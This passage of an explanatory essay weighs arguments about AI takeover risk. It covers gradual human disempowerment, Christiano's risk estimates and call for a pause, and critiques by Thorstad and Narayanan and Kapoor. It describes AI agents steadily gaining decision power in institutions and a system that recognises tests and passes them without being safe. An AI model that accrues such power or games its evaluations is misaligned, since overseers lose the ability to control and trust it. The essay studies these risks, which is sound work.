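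Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to worsen losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-generated culture could affect what voters want. Competition would also put any one company or country that held back at a disadvantage. They conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system planning it.

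Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied on the forum LessWrong that this is implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its owner intends. People with loyal and highly capable advisers could ask whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. This is a serious objection to the claim that the process would be irreversible, but it is less convincing about the early stages. The hospital's agent was loyal too, and the managers had no particular reason to ask. Managers who did ask might also learn that keeping their influence would mean falling behind a neighbouring hospital.

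Another reply is that people could still own companies and live on the profits even if nobody needed their labour. This would protect those who own something, as long as governments kept enforcing their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would last once the state no longer depended on its citizens, but democracies already pay pensions to retired people, largely because retired people vote.

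The paper offers a theory and does not measure how far such a process has gone. Almost everything its local version requires already exists, since people readily approve agents' requests and hospitals do cut staff. For the process to extend to a whole society, many institutions would have to move in the same direction for years without laws or elections turning them back. A slow process gives people more chances to react than a sudden takeover would, but less reason to do so at any given moment. The two could also combine, because an agent that did have mistaken aims could gain power much more easily in a hospital that had already handed over its admissions.

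### Christiano's warning and the case against it

In November 2026 Christiano told the Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He helped to invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings, heads the Alignment Research Center, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He was giving his own views. Wells quotes him as saying that the risk over three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down.

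These figures are roughly consistent. A steady risk of 10% a year gives 27% over three years, and a 50% risk over the same period would require about 21% a year, which matches his higher estimate for development at full speed. They are still one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

His main reason is the pace of progress. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, developers will within a year build superintelligence, meaning systems far better than humans at almost everything. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such systems under control. Developers would rely partly on AI systems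 to find a solution while those systems were rapidly improving.

Christiano doubts that companies could slow down safely at that stage. If a company delayed a dangerous model, somebody might steal it or the methods behind it. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. He admits that few people share this view.

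His scenario is much more about developers making models more capable than about deployed agents growing as they work. A system could become dangerous inside a data centre before any shop or hospital had approved it, so rules about approving changes to deployed agents would do little to prevent this. The scenario also depends on improvement speeding up sharply, which the experiments with self-improving agents haven't shown.

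In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad questions that acceleration. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that progress tends to stall on the slowest step, such as building hardware or running experiments. AI systems have since taken over a good deal of research, so his doubts about what they could contribute now look weaker. His argument about slow steps is harder to dismiss because, although a proof needs little besides computing power, a new chip factory takes years to build.

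In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against the warning. They distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people can limit the power of even very capable AI systems through access controls, monitoring and law. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a system would have to work reliably on low-stakes tasks before anyone trusted it with more dangerous ones, and that a badly misaligned system would fail before reaching that point.

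That is a good reason to doubt that an obviously faulty agent would gain much power. The reason is weaker for an agent that changes, because its success in minor matters is evidence about an earlier version. The hospital's agent proved itself at every stage, and people kept giving it more to decide because of that record. Christiano would add that a system able to recognise tests could pass them without being safe.

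Both sides have reason to want better security at AI companies, since Narayanan and Kapoor rely on working access controls and Christiano needs a way to pause without the models being stolen. They disagree about whether to stop improving the algorithms while security catches up. A pause of six to 12 months would delay useful products for little benefit if superintelligence is decades away. But if there is a one in three chance of it arriving within a year, those months could be most of the time left before it does.
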